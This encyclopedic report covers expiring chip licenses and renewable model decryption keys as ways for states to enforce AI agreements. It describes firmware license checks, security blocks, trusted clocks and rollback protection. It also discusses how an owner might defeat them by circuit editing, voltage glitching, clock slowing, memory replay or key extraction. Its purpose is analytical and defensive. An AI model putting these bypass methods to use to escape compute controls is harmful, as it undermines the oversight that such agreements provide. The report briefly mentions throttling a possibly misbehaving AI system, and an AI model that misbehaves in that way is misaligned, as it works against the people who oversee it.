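# Expiring decryption licenses and key renewal as a means of enforcing AI agreements

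## What expiring licenses are and where the proposal came from

An expiring license is a signed digital message that lets an AI chip work, or lets a computer decrypt an AI model, for a limited time or a limited amount of use. When the license runs out, the chip or model stops until its operator obtains another. Researchers first proposed building such licensing into AI chips so the United States could keep some control over the chips it exports. Later proposals would use it to enforce AI agreements between states. A state that caught its partner cheating could decline to sign the next license and would not need to send anyone into a data center.

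Two rival states, A and B, might agree to limit a class of models, such as those able to break into well-defended computer networks without human help. Under the agreement, each state may run these models only in data centers it has declared and for purposes both have approved. Every AI chip in those data centers needs a new license every thirty days (an illustrative figure), and a license is valid only if both states have signed it. If B turns away an inspection team after a year of routine renewals, A can stop signing. B's chips would then run until their current licenses expired and halt. A's chips would also halt if B stopped signing in response. In a variant of the agreement, the chips need no license, but both states must renew the key that decrypts the restricted models. If A refused to renew it, B's data centers would keep working but could no longer run those models.

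In this report, the issuer is the person, body or group of states whose signature makes a license valid. Renewal means issuing a new license, and refusal means deliberately deciding not to issue one. A lapse occurs when a license expires without a replacement, whether because the issuer refused or because of a technical fault such as a broken cable.

### The cryptography involved

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights in readable form can run the model, and the weights are easy to copy. Developers train and run large models on accelerators, specialized chips such as data-center GPUs, which are harder to obtain and come from a handful of companies. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues for regulating through hardware because data and algorithms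 spread easily, while a chip is a physical object that one party can withhold from another. The paper also cites an estimate that high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so controls on them would affect few other chips.

Encryption makes data unusable without a key, which is a long number. Whoever controls the key to a model's encrypted weights decides who can use the model, wherever the weights are stored, as long as no unencrypted copy has leaked.

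Most of the designs use pairs of keys. The holder keeps the private key secret and makes the public key available to everyone. The holder uses the private key to compute a digital signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the message came from that holder and has not been altered. A license is a message signed in this way by its issuer. James Petrie, who worked on several of the chip designs, explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) that the manufacturer hardwires the issuer's public key into the circuit while the private key stays with the issuer, so an adversary who takes the chip apart finds no secret to extract. If an agreement calls for several issuers, the chip can check several signatures and require a minimum number of them, called the quorum.

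Key pairs can also be used to send secrets. Anyone can encrypt data with a device's public key, but only the device with the matching private key can decrypt it. A developer could use this to send a model that only one particular machine can decrypt.

An issuer will usually want to know what it is licensing, and a device can provide this information through attestation. The device signs a statement of its identity, software and state with its own private key, and others can check the signature against the manufacturer's record of the device's public key. Attestation often relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that is meant to keep out even the machine's owner. If the protection holds, the owner cannot fake a statement signed inside it or read a decryption key used there.

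### Why a missing license works where a stop command fails

A more obvious design, in which B's chips run until A sends them a "stop" message, would let B block the message. It has to pass through B's building, where B owns the routers and cables and can unplug them. A chip that receives nothing can't distinguish between A sending nothing and B intercepting a message, so it keeps computing.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in a footnote to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that refusing to renew a time-limited license is the only reliable kind of remote off switch, because the owner "ultimately controls what information reaches" the device and could block any stop signal. Petrie's 2025 paper on off-switches makes the same argument using the example of stolen chips, which may be in an unknown place, physically shielded and cut off from the internet. It calls the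 alternative, a license that lapses unless renewed, a "deadman's switch", after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go.

With a license that expires, cutting the cable only hurts the owner, because B needs a new message signed with A's private key. This follows from logic alone, but it shows only that blocking messages no longer helps. B might still alter the chip so that it skips the check, use one license twice, hoard licenses in advance or steal the private key. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) lists all of these as attacks that a design must withstand. Enforcement therefore depends on how well the chip is engineered instead of on the network, where the owner can always block messages.

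The drawback of expiring licenses is that a chip stops whenever a renewal fails to arrive, whatever the cause. In case the connection between chips and issuer is severed, Petrie recommends licenses that last for days at least, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback. Destroying every copy of the signing keys would disable the chips for good, so Petrie also proposes keeping backups in several places. A stop command would have neither problem, because a chip that waits for one keeps running when communication fails.

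Some designs also include a mechanism that acts immediately and is easy to confuse with refusal. In the scheme of Petrie and colleagues, the chip sits in a sealed enclosure with sensors, and a break-in causes the device to wipe its secret keys and, optionally, to blow microscopic fuses that ruin the chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism separate from the processor that handles licenses so that no one can trigger it remotely.

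### What can lapse

The proposals attach expiry dates to permissions of very different reach, and a refusal disables only what depends on the permission in question.

The broadest kind of license covers all use of the chip. In Petrie's 2024 design, an accelerator without a valid license cannot run any computation, so a weather simulation stops along with the restricted model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a slightly milder proposal from RAND, an American research organization, in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its license expires. A job that took a day would then take more than three months.

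A license can also cover only some of a chip's uses. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring one only for particular actions, such as very large training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers chips that need a signature for each workload. It estimates that this option is two to five years away and warns that the verifier may need substantial access to the developer's algorithms to judge what it is approving. To soften the effect of a lapsed license, every device could also have baseline permissions, which are uses it always allows. Petrie and colleagues liken these to a bill of rights for chip owners. Candidates include work on clusters too small to be dangerous and running specific models that the authorities have already approved as safe.

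Permission to decrypt one model is much narrower. When it lapses, that model stops running on the machines that depend on the key, and everything else in the data center continues. The lapse does not affect a copy that someone has already extracted in readable form. Petrie and colleagues describe part of the mechanism, which is to encrypt weights so that only named devices can decrypt them. One use they have in mind is for a leading state to place a model on a rival's chips and give the rival irrevocable private use of it, without letting the rival modify the model or pass it on. An expiry date on the key would instead make that access temporary.

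The set of rules that a chip enforces, such as a block on training runs above a certain amount of computation, can also expire. Petrie and colleagues propose giving each ruleset a fixed life, because the parties will want to change the rules as the technology changes and an owner might prefer the old ones. A device with an expired ruleset would stop or fall back on its baseline permissions until the owner installed the new one. Petrie and colleagues mention three months as a possible interval for compulsory firmware updates. A ruleset would generally be the same for everyone, so whoever controls it cannot easily single out one party, whereas A can withhold B's license and sign everyone else's.

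Petrie and colleagues also describe "binding commitments", rules that an owner places on its own chips for a fixed period and cannot remove early. When a commitment expires, the restriction ends and the chip keeps working. They suggest that parties renew these commitments some time before they expire, so that the others get some warning if one party plans to let its commitment lapse. Because expiry can lift a restriction as well as impose one, a treaty that relied on it would have to specify what a device does by default once the date has passed.

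### From export control to agreements between rivals

Fist (2024) reports that in November 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, and the security company Mithril Security showed how the security module of an ordinary Intel processor could restrict unauthorized use of an AI model. The main starting point for similar controls on chips is *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published on January 8 of that year. The announcement by CNAS (2024) lists its authors as Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers.

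The report proposed "operating licenses". A security module on each data-center AI chip would make the chip's operation depend on a license key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, much as a company unlocks proprietary software. CNAS envisaged refusing renewal if the owner turned out to have acquired the chip in violation of an export agreement, or if the user would not take part in a legally required verification process. The report argued that much of the technology was already in wide use. For example, iPhones use on-chip mechanisms to block unauthorized applications, and Google remotely checks that the chips in its data centers have not been compromised. But the report acknowledged that manufacturers do not typically build these products to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. It estimated that leading firms could close this gap in 18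 months at best and four years at worst. The report mentions international agreements only among "later applications".

RAND's paper, with Gabriel Kulp as first author, followed ten days later and used the name "offline licensing". Its aim was, if anything, more specific. The subtitle, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, refers to technical solutions that would exempt chips from two US export-control classifications. In exchange for having a lock, a chip might be sold to customers who could not otherwise buy one. Later in 2024, Petrie proposed a version of the same bargain for chips already sold, with the lock added by a firmware update. Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take three months, and said that Nvidia's H100 appeared from public documents to have the necessary security features.

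Enforcing an agreement between equals differs from enforcing export controls. Under export controls, the exporting state sets the terms, a regulator or manufacturer on its side signs the licenses, and the buyer accepts because it would otherwise get no chips. Licenses are often refused over plain matters of fact, such as an inspection that finds chips missing. In the example of A and B, neither state would want the other to hold the only signing key, and a refusal would more likely rest on a contested judgment about compliance. The 2025 design by Petrie and colleagues partly addresses this by allowing licenses that need the signatures of all, or a majority, of a set of governments, and by making the whole mechanism open source so that each side can audit it.

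Under a treaty, the likely attacker is also different: a state that openly tries to unlock chips in its possession. Petrie's off-switch paper treats this as the more ambitious case and takes as its main adversary a clandestine non-state project with about a billion dollars. Such a state may also be able to make its own chips. No signature scheme can stop it from producing accelerators without the mechanism, and Petrie and colleagues admit that it could gradually leave an agreement this way.

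The move towards treaties began within months of the CNAS report. In July, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024) called for chips that could enforce an updatable set of rules, including licensing schemes, and that no one could bypass without destroying the device. In August, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) presented such a chip in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* as a response to AI's implications for international security. Their 2025 report sketches what it calls a hypothetical sequence of events, in which US export controls and commercial demand for security pay for the first versions, and governments that later want an agreement find the equipment already in many data centers.

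*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) explains why negotiators might want controls in the chip. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but a visitor to a data center would find no physical trace that distinguishes a permitted computation from a prohibited one. O'Gara, RAND's Kulp and colleagues see licensing as a way to make countries more confident in each other's compliance, which would give them more reason to cooperate. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include offline licensing among the tools for a worldwide halt to training runs above a set amount of computation, and acknowledge that some mechanisms requiring hardware changes are not yet ready for deployment.

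No current AI agreement is known to use expiring licenses. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical, and on September 10, 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* described the CNAS license as a proposal. The commercial product most similar to RAND's scheme is Intel On Demand, which Intel uses to control access to features of its processors. Even if two governments agreed on a design now, new accelerators would take years to develop and longer to replace those already installed.

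## How an accelerator license is issued, used up and renewed

O'Gara and colleagues summarize RAND's scheme, which divides a licensing mechanism into three parts. The license permits a certain amount of computing, a meter in the chip counts how much the owner has used, and a throttling action slows or stops the chip when that amount is used up. Petrie describes these parts in the most detail, in two papers. His 2024 design relies on security features that many AI chips already have, and his 2025 design adds new circuits to the chip.

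### A license check in firmware

Petrie's 2024 design puts the license check in firmware, the low-level software that a chip loads when it starts up. A license is a small file containing one chip's identity number, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace the chip's work. The issuer signs the file with its private key. Petrie's example license allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under eight days of continuous running on a chip that ticks 1.5 billion times a second (a round figure for illustration).

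To renew its licenses, the owner collects the identity numbers of its chips and sends them to the issuer. This can be done by email, so the chips need no internet connection. If the issuer approves, it signs new licenses, which the manufacturer could pass on through its existing servers. Petrie would keep the manufacturer out of the decision, because a manufacturer might approve a doubtful customer to avoid bad publicity.

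Whenever the chip starts up or uses up an allowance, it searches its memory for a license that passes four checks:

1. The identity number in the license matches the chip's own. Otherwise one license could run thousands of chips.
2. The license number is higher than that of any license the chip has accepted before. Otherwise the owner could use one license forever.
3. The allowance is a reasonable number (a negative one, for example, fails).
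4. The signature matches the issuer's public key, which the firmware contains.

If a license passes, the chip records its number, adds the license's cycles to its meter and works normally. The meter counts down as the clock ticks. At zero, the chip halts and searches for another license. An owner who has loaded several licenses will hardly notice the change. If the chip finds none, it sends an error message that more are needed and blocks all computation until one arrives.

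A chip loses whatever remains of its current license when it is switched off. To preserve the remainder, the chip would have to record it in memory that the chip can rewrite but the owner cannot. Otherwise, the owner could copy the memory's contents while the license was unused and restore them after it ran out.

### Keeping the owner out of the firmware and the memory

An owner who could load their own firmware could leave out the license check. Many chips already prevent this with secure boot, in which the chip verifies the manufacturer's signature on the firmware before starting it. The manufacturer's signing key then matters as much as the issuer's, because whoever holds it can sign firmware that omits the check or contains a different issuer's public key. Petrie warns of key theft and of an employee inserting a back door. Even if every license needed signatures from two rival states,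 A and B, a manufacturer under A's jurisdiction could release A's chips from the scheme with one firmware update.

The owner might also load an old, validly signed version of the firmware from before the manufacturer introduced licensing. Rollback protection stops this with a counter that holds the lowest version number the chip will accept and can only go up. The owner has to advance the counter when it installs the new firmware, and the chip can confirm through attestation that this has happened. If a release has a flaw, though, a chip that never receives the corrected version stays open to attack, because its counter still permits the flawed one. An issuer could prevent this by requiring proof that the chip runs the latest version before each renewal, provided the issuer learns of the flaw before the owner does.

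The chip also has to keep a record of which licenses it has used. Ordinary flash memory is poorly suited to this because an owner with physical access can write to it. Signing the record would not help, since the owner could save a genuine early record and restore it later. Petrie's preferred solution is a set of microscopic fuses that the chip can blow but nobody can repair. He guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license used up one fuse, a chip with a hundred of them could take weekly licenses for less than two years, so a designer with few fuses has reason to give each license a bigger allowance. A chip without suitable memory could instead generate a random number at every start and accept only a license issued for that number. It would then need no record of old licenses, but its owner would have to contact the issuer after every restart.

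Petrie bases his belief that Nvidia's H100 has the necessary features on a short passage in a product brief, which mentions secure boot and rollback protection. He infers from the rollback protection that the chip has protected memory, but says he does not know how much of that memory is free.

Even with all three features, an attacker can target the meter or the halt. They might tamper with the wiring so that cycles go uncounted, or find a way to run the chip that never triggers the comparison between use and allowance. Petrie suggests keeping several meters and discarding the rest of the license if their counts differ. He offers no general defense against an attack that disables the halt itself, because the answer depends on how a manufacturer builds it. He concedes that physical attacks can defeat the firmware version, but hopes they would need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat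 reliably on thousands of chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate the tamper resistance of firmware licensing as low.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

With the firmware design, a single successful bypass unlocks the whole chip. In September 2025 Petrie proposed spreading the check over thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks. Each block controls a simple operation the chip cannot work without. One might handle part of the chip's addition, and another might route data left if an address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1.

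A block's allowance is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce because it is used only once, and the chip sends it to the issuer through the owner. The issuer signs a license that is valid only for that nonce. The block checks the signature against the public key wired into its circuit and adds the licensed amount to its allowance, then subtracts one each time it performs its operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing the operation, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

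The nonce makes a record of old licenses unnecessary, because each license works only with the nonce it was issued for. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier license at about 10^-25, assuming 36 trillion earlier licenses. The factors in his footnote multiply to a tenth of that total, which would make a match even less likely. Because the public key is hardwired, an owner with the manufacturer's signing key could no longer replace it by installing new firmware.

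The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of a block and has about 9,000 logic gates in a compact version. From this, Petrie calculates that a whole block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would then need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100, and he estimates they would take up about the same share of the chip's area.

An attacker who disables one block gains almost nothing, since the others still won't work. Petrie writes in one place that the attacker must get around "every single" block and in another that it must disable the majority. The weaker claim is safer to rely on, because some workloads may not need every part of a chip. Either requirement would be hard to meet. Suppose an attacker with a circuit-editing tool has a 99.9% chance of bypassing each block without damaging the chip, independently of the others. It would get through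 5,000 blocks on about one chip in 150, and through all 10,000 on about one in 22,000. The 99.9% figure is invented, but the example shows why attacking a batch of chips could cost far more than attacking a single block in a laboratory.

Petrie adds that designers can place the license circuit right beside the operation it controls, so that a clumsy cut ruins both. The features on the most advanced chips are also too fine for most editing tools to resolve. Attackers sometimes use a jolt of voltage or a laser pulse to make a circuit skip a check. He proposes having the blocks run their checks at random times, so that one pulse can't make them all skip.

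All of this assumes that the blocks fail separately, but some failures would affect every block at once. If 10,000 blocks share a design with a logical error, one attack can defeat them all. So could a stolen issuer's key, or a quantum computer able to work out the private key from the public one. Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block on each chip, designed by different teams and based on different mathematics. One kind shares a secret key with the issuer and needs no public-key cryptography. Another uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits, the issuer keeps a copy, and each license must supply the 50 bits that the nonce selects. After about 100 licenses, roughly five years' worth, half the bits may have been revealed. An attacker would then need some 34 million guesses to forge a license, which would take about a year with a one-second delay for each guess.

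Samar Ansari of the University of Chester doubts that 40,000 transistors per block would be enough. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari argues from experience with smartcards and payment terminals that protection against glitches and against eavesdropping on a circuit's power use would take up more space. Eavesdropping matters less for Petrie's main block, which contains no secret, than for the kind that holds a secret key. An underestimate also looks tolerable, since 10,000 blocks with five times as many transistors each would still use only 2.5% of an H100's total.

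The number of nonces and licenses may be a bigger problem than chip area. A chip with 10,000 blocks, each with its own 128-bit nonce, would send out 160 kilobytes at each renewal. Petrie's figure of about 10 kilobytes fits a chip with closer to a thousand blocks, and even at that size he expects operators of isolated data centers to worry that outgoing nonces could be used to smuggle out data. If every block needs its own license, a site with 100,000 accelerators of 10,000 blocks each would need a billion signatures per renewal. O'Gara and colleagues list verifying licenses for hundreds of thousands of chips as an open question.

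### What the license should count

A treaty's drafters would probably find it most natural to measure licenses in calendar time, for example by making a license valid until March 1. Another advantage of a date is that the license expires even if it goes unused. But the chip would need a clock that the owner cannot set back and that keeps running when the power is disconnected. O'Gara and colleagues treat secure clocks and secure power sources as components that need separate development.

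Petrie chose clock cycles for his first design because every AI chip can already count them and because they track running time closely. Many chips also have several clocks, so one can be checked against another. An owner who slows the clock makes the license last longer, but the chip does correspondingly less work each second. A cycle count doesn't show what the chip is doing, so it suits a license that simply turns the chip on or off. A license measured in cycles also has no expiry date. In the 2024 design, a license that B received in January and never loaded would still be good in December, which gives a state planning to leave an agreement a reason to save up licenses. Petrie proposes that owners prove through attestation that they have used their old licenses before they get more. His 2025 design makes saving harder, since the issuer can only sign for a nonce that a block has already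 produced.

Counting arithmetic operations comes closer to what AI rules tend to regulate. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose a systemic risk, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would give each chip a budget of operations. They point out that a developer could split a large training run into smaller ones that each stay under the cap. A chip can also do arithmetic in more than one way. RAND's list of things to meter, which O'Gara and colleagues reproduce, has separate entries for floating-point units, used for accurate work, and integer units, used for fast work. If a license counted only one of them, the chip's owner would have an incentive to move work to the other.

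The same list includes energy, transfers to memory, and traffic between chips. Traffic between chips indicates that many of them are working on one model. Using several measures together makes tampering harder. The H100 already has counters for many of these quantities. Ansari considers these counters the cheapest starting point but the weakest against a determined owner, because their makers intended them for debugging and firmware can access them.

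### Halting the chip or slowing it down

Petrie's firmware design stops all computation at zero. RAND's scheme, according to Ansari, leaves the chip with 1% of its performance. This does less harm if a license lapses by accident, since the owner can still run small jobs and diagnose the fault. But a site with 100,000 accelerators would keep the throughput of about 1,000. That would be too little for a large training run, though a model that the owner has already trained could still answer some requests. If A and B wanted to stop each other from using models that can break into computer networks, even this limited use might worry them.

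A chip can also lose one ability and keep the rest. O'Gara and colleagues mention limiting only memory transfers. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, explored this approach by simulating restrictions on the internal memory of an Nvidia A100, an older data-center chip, as it ran typical large language model calculations. Cutting the capacity of a shared memory store to one-eighth slowed the stage in which a model reads its prompt by up to 80% and hardly affected the stage in which it writes its answer. Making the same store eight times slower to respond slowed writing by 80% and barely affected reading. The added circuitry was tiny, and the chip settled into its new speed within 80,000 cycles of a change, a small fraction of a second.

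An 80% cut leaves a fifth of the speed, twenty times what RAND's scheme would leave. Ma and Forzani had a different purpose, to slow a possibly misbehaving AI system while people investigate. They also assume that neither the AI system nor its human helpers can alter the chip. That assumption is in doubt when enforcing a treaty, so the simulation shows only that a chip could slow selected work if its owner did not tamper with the mechanism.

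### Intel's commercial version

Intel On Demand, under which buyers of Intel's Xeon server processors paid for a license to unlock features already present in the silicon, is the closest thing to a market test of chip licensing. It now appears to be over. Shilov reports in *Intel quietly kills controversial Software Defined Silicon initiative* that in November 2025 Intel archived the public code that supported it. TechRadar's *Widely panned is an understatement* compares it with a scheme some fifteen years earlier, in which Intel sold activation codes for extra memory and processing features on a single model and soon gave up after a hostile reception. According to TechRadar, buyers in any market expect the full use of hardware they have paid for.

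Intel showed that a manufacturer can ship a locked capability and open it with a license, but its lock had far less to withstand than a treaty's would. A business customer who broke the lock would gain some processor features and risk a lawsuit and its relationship with a supplier. Few would pay for a laboratory to cut into the chip. A failure also mattered less, because a customer without a license still had a working processor. In the example of A and B, the owner is a state that no court can easily reach, and by breaking the lock it would regain the use of its entire AI infrastructure.

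### How close the designs are to working

In 2024 Petrie estimated that firmware licensing could reach new and existing chips within twelve months in the best case, and that a robust version would take about six months to develop. He thought the task was probably simpler than Nvidia's 2021 restriction on cryptocurrency mining, which had to tell one kind of work from another. His estimate assumed a willing manufacturer, and none is known to have introduced such licensing. In April 2026 Ansari classed hardware off-switches, and hardware-enforced licensing in general, as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without working prototypes. Nobody had manufactured Petrie's security blocks or tested them against physical attack. Ansari considered training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties even less developed, and classed them as speculative.

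Ansari acknowledges that these ratings are one author's reading of published work, and secret projects may be further along. Ansari takes the timeline from a CNAS report, which estimates 18 months to four years for development and four more years until enough of the world's chips have the mechanism. Counted from April 2026, that gives a date between late 2031 and 2034. So few companies now make advanced chips that governments could still insist on the mechanism, and Ansari estimates that this period may end around 2032 or last until about 2036. If it ends around 2032, only the fastest development would be in time.

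*WADJET* (2026) describes a working prototype of a related design. A gate in front of an accelerator admits only jobs that an authority has sealed with a secret key, and a sequence counter keeps track of them. The prototype runs at 125 million cycles a second on an inexpensive development board with a programmable chip. Its authority approves whole jobs, whereas Petrie's issuer would grant an allowance. The prototype demonstrates the logic of refusing unauthorized work in real hardware, but its chip is far smaller than an H100, it trusts the program that loads the key, and it does not address attacks on the hardware by its owner.

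The designs also differ in whom they are meant to stop:

| Design | Adversary | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Petrie's firmware license, 2024 | Thieves, smugglers and unapproved buyers; open to physical attack | Written design |
| RAND's offline licensing, as Ansari reports it | Not settled; RAND calls for more research on chips in an adversary's possession | Proposal |
| Petrie's security blocks, 2025 | A secret non-state project with about $1 billion, unlocking 10,000 chips or more; a state as the harder case | Written design |
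| Ma and Forzani's throttling | An AI system or a person who cannot alter the chip | Simulation |

Ansari argues that protection against states need not be perfect. Even a state with specialized laboratories could not edit thousands of chips one by one, so it would do better to corrupt the design or the factory and affect every chip in a production run. For the remaining attacks, Ansari would settle for chips that show inspectors signs of tampering, much as seals do for nuclear inspectors. This works well while an agreement is in force and the owner fears discovery, but it helps much less after a refusal. By then A has already accused B of cheating and inspectors may no longer have access, so B has little to lose by opening its chips in plain view. An expiring license has to work in this setting, which CNAS's 2024 report called "openly adversarial".

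## How a model's decryption key can be made to expire

In the variant of A and B's agreement that leaves the chips unlicensed, both states must keep renewing the key that decrypts a restricted model. It is hard to make such a key expire because decryption does not depend on the date. Decryption is a calculation that turns encrypted weights and a key into readable weights, and it will give the same result in ten years. An issuer can label the key "valid until March 1", but anyone who knows the key can ignore the label. A model key therefore expires only if some device holds it, hides it from the machine's owner and erases it on time.

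### Where the key is kept

If B's engineers can read the model key, they can copy it, and A has no way to take the copies back. A's later refusal to renew the key would not stop them from decrypting the model.

At the other extreme, the issuer, A, could never send out the key. Refusal would then take effect at once, but A would have to run the model on its own machines while B sent in requests, as customers of a cloud service do. A would see every request, which few governments would accept for something as sensitive as network defense.

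As an intermediate option, the issuer can wrap the model key by encrypting it with the public key of one particular device. B can store the wrapped key but can't decrypt it. The device decrypts it inside a protected part of the processor, and the issuer relies on the device to stop using the key at the agreed time. Some computers can already do this on a small scale. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many PCs and servers, has its own clock, and *SvTPM* (2019) gives the example of a key that the module accepts for one day and then makes unusable.

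### One renewal cycle

A full cycle for A and B might run as follows. It combines parts of several published designs, and the thirty-day period is again only an example.

1. Protected hardware generates a random model key and encrypts the weights with it. Only the encrypted weights leave that hardware.
2. The issuer wraps the model key separately for each accelerator on a list of declared devices, and holds on to the results.
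3. An accelerator requests its key. It sends a nonce and an attestation of its identity and software, signed with its own private key.
4. The issuer checks the attestation against the manufacturer's records and the software that both states have approved. If everything matches, it sends the wrapped key with an end date thirty days away, and signs the whole message together with the nonce.
5. The accelerator checks the signature, nonce and date, unwraps the key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.
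6. If no new release arrives within thirty days, the accelerator stops the model and erases both the key and the decrypted weights.

The last step has to succeed on every accelerator because they all decrypt the same weights. If B extracts the key from one device in 100,000, it can decrypt its stored copy and run the model on any suitable hardware.

The first step is harder if B trained the model itself, because B's developers would normally have worked with unencrypted weights throughout training. Petrie and colleagues propose that the training chips encrypt weights before sending them anywhere and log which devices receive them. B could then show that the weights had gone only to specific devices. But *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that efforts to protect models inside trusted execution environments focus mainly on running finished models and do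 not yet cover training. Until they do, an expiring key works better for a model that A supplies to B than for one B trained itself.

### Wrapping a key in practice

A detailed design already exists for the middle of the cycle. *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) describes a way to protect commercial models on edge devices, such as in-car computers, where the main processor and the AI processor share memory. Naskar first showed the need for this protection by running a program with administrator rights on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for running AI models. The program read every byte of three models' weights from shared memory without exploiting any software flaw.

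Tessera uses three layers of keys. The manufacturer gives each device a key pair and burns the private key into fuses that only a secure part of the chip can read. The developer encrypts each model with a random 256-bit key, then wraps that key for one device, together with a fingerprint of the certificate that identifies the approved application. When the application starts, the secure part unwraps the key, checks that the fingerprint matches, and loads the key directly into a decryption engine. The engine sits between the shared memory and the AI processor and decrypts the weights 64 bytes at a time, so only the piece of the model in use is readable.

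Tessera also does most of what a device needs to do when a key expires. Whenever the operating system interrupts the model to run something else, the hardware wipes the decrypted weights and clears the key from the engine. Naskar calculates that this would take 5 to 10 microseconds. But when the model resumes, the secure part loads the key again. The design has no end date or renewal, so a wrapped key that B saved today would still open in ten years. A designer could put an end date in the same encrypted message as the key. B couldn't change the date, because an altered message fails to decrypt, but the chip would need a trustworthy clock to check the date against.

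Tessera is still a design on paper, and Naskar leaves attacks that open the chip or disturb its voltage out of scope. The projected loss of less than 2% of memory bandwidth applies to small devices, whose memory is far slower than a data-center accelerator's. Naskar considers the closest existing product to be Nvidia's H100, which has a confidential computing mode with attestation and encrypted memory. But *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) says Nvidia did not claim that its confidential computing could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

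Renewing wrapped keys would require little data and relatively few signatures. With the smaller of Naskar's two key sizes, each wrapped key is 256 bytes, so a site with 100,000 accelerators would need about 26 megabytes and 100,000 signatures per renewal. Petrie's security blocks might need a billion signatures for the same site.

### A clock the owner cannot set back

Petrie and Aarne's design requires, among other things, a reliable real-time clock, but B controls the building, the power supply and the network. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025) explains that trusted execution environments usually don't protect their time sources. A TPM doesn't fully solve the problem either, because its owner can configure its clock to run up to 32.5% slow, which would stretch thirty days to about 44. B would lose no computing speed by doing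 this, because the slowed clock only tracks the date and doesn't pace the chip's work.

Recent work on cars and connected devices shows how a processor can protect its own timer. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) presents Keyfort, a toolkit for processors based on the open RISC-V standard. The timer in these processors advances at a constant rate, but any firmware with the highest privileges can normally overwrite it. In Keyfort, a small trusted program called the security monitor takes control of the timer at startup and locks out other firmware. This part of the toolkit needs only about 50 lines of code.

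However, the timer counts from the last restart. If a device used it to enforce a thirty-day limit and kept the key across restarts, B could restart the device every 29 days and use the model forever. Keyfort can also measure how long a protected program has been running, which a carmaker might use to bill for a feature by the hour. That count resets whenever the device reloads the program.

A device could instead ask a trusted server for the time. *SoK* (2025), a survey of digital clocks, notes that the trusted timing services it reviews for protected environments do not include secure synchronization with outside time. One difficulty is that B could delay the server's reply. If the server signs a message giving the time as noon on February 1 and B holds it back for three days, the device's clock will be three days slow. To prevent this, the device can put a nonce in each request and reject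 any reply that takes more than, say, a minute by its own timer. B could then block every reply, so the device would also have to stop after running for too long without one. The time server would then be a second issuer, because it could shut down the model by not replying.

Machines can also check one another's clocks. In a protocol called Triad, a machine that has lost track of time gets the time from another machine in its cluster or, if that fails, from a time server. The 2025 analysis of Triad found that an attacker could shift the clock on one machine and spread the error to others. *TriHaRd* (2025) has machines compare clocks without adjusting their own to match. This works against a limited number of machines that report false times, but B hosts every machine in a data center it owns and might be able to tamper with them all.

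### Stopping an old copy of memory from restoring the key

Restoring an old copy of memory could bring back an erased key, just as it could revive a used chip license. B could copy an accelerator's storage on day 20 of a thirty-day license, switch the accelerator off on day 31, and write the copy back. When the accelerator restarted, its storage would contain a genuine record of a license with ten days left. Chockler and Gotsman point out that a trusted execution environment can't prevent this by itself, because it protects a program only while the program is running.

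Keyfort prevents this with a counter that can only go up. Many storage chips contain a small area that rejects replayed writes, and the security monitor keeps the counter there. Each time a protected program saves its state, it can advance the counter and include the new number in the encrypted record. After a restart, the program compares the number in the record with the counter. B's copy from day 20 would contain a lower number, so the program would reject it.

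B might also run two copies of the same program. If a license allowed a thousand hours of use and each copy kept its own count, B would get two thousand. By default, Keyfort won't start a second copy while one is active. It also won't load older versions of the software. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) describes a practical problem with blocking older versions. Administrators often need to return to an earlier release when a new one crashes, and earlier protection schemes treated every such step as an attack. A treaty's designers could keep separate counters for the software and the license, so that restoring an old release didn't also restore an expired key.

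Wilde and colleagues found that keeping this record added less than 1.5% to running time in their tests. But they assume that nobody has compromised the hardware or the security monitor, and a state trying to recover a model would attack those. If B read an accelerator's private key, it could ignore the clock and the counter and unwrap any key message it had saved. Petrie and Aarne suggest deriving the device's secret key from the electrical properties of a conductive mesh in its enclosure, so that breaking in would destroy the key. This needs no battery, but measuring the mesh might take seconds, which they consider too slow to stop some attacks without additional sensors. O'Gara and colleagues add that such defenses have not yet been tested extensively on the high-performance chips used for AI.

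### A stored end date, a fresh release or new encryption

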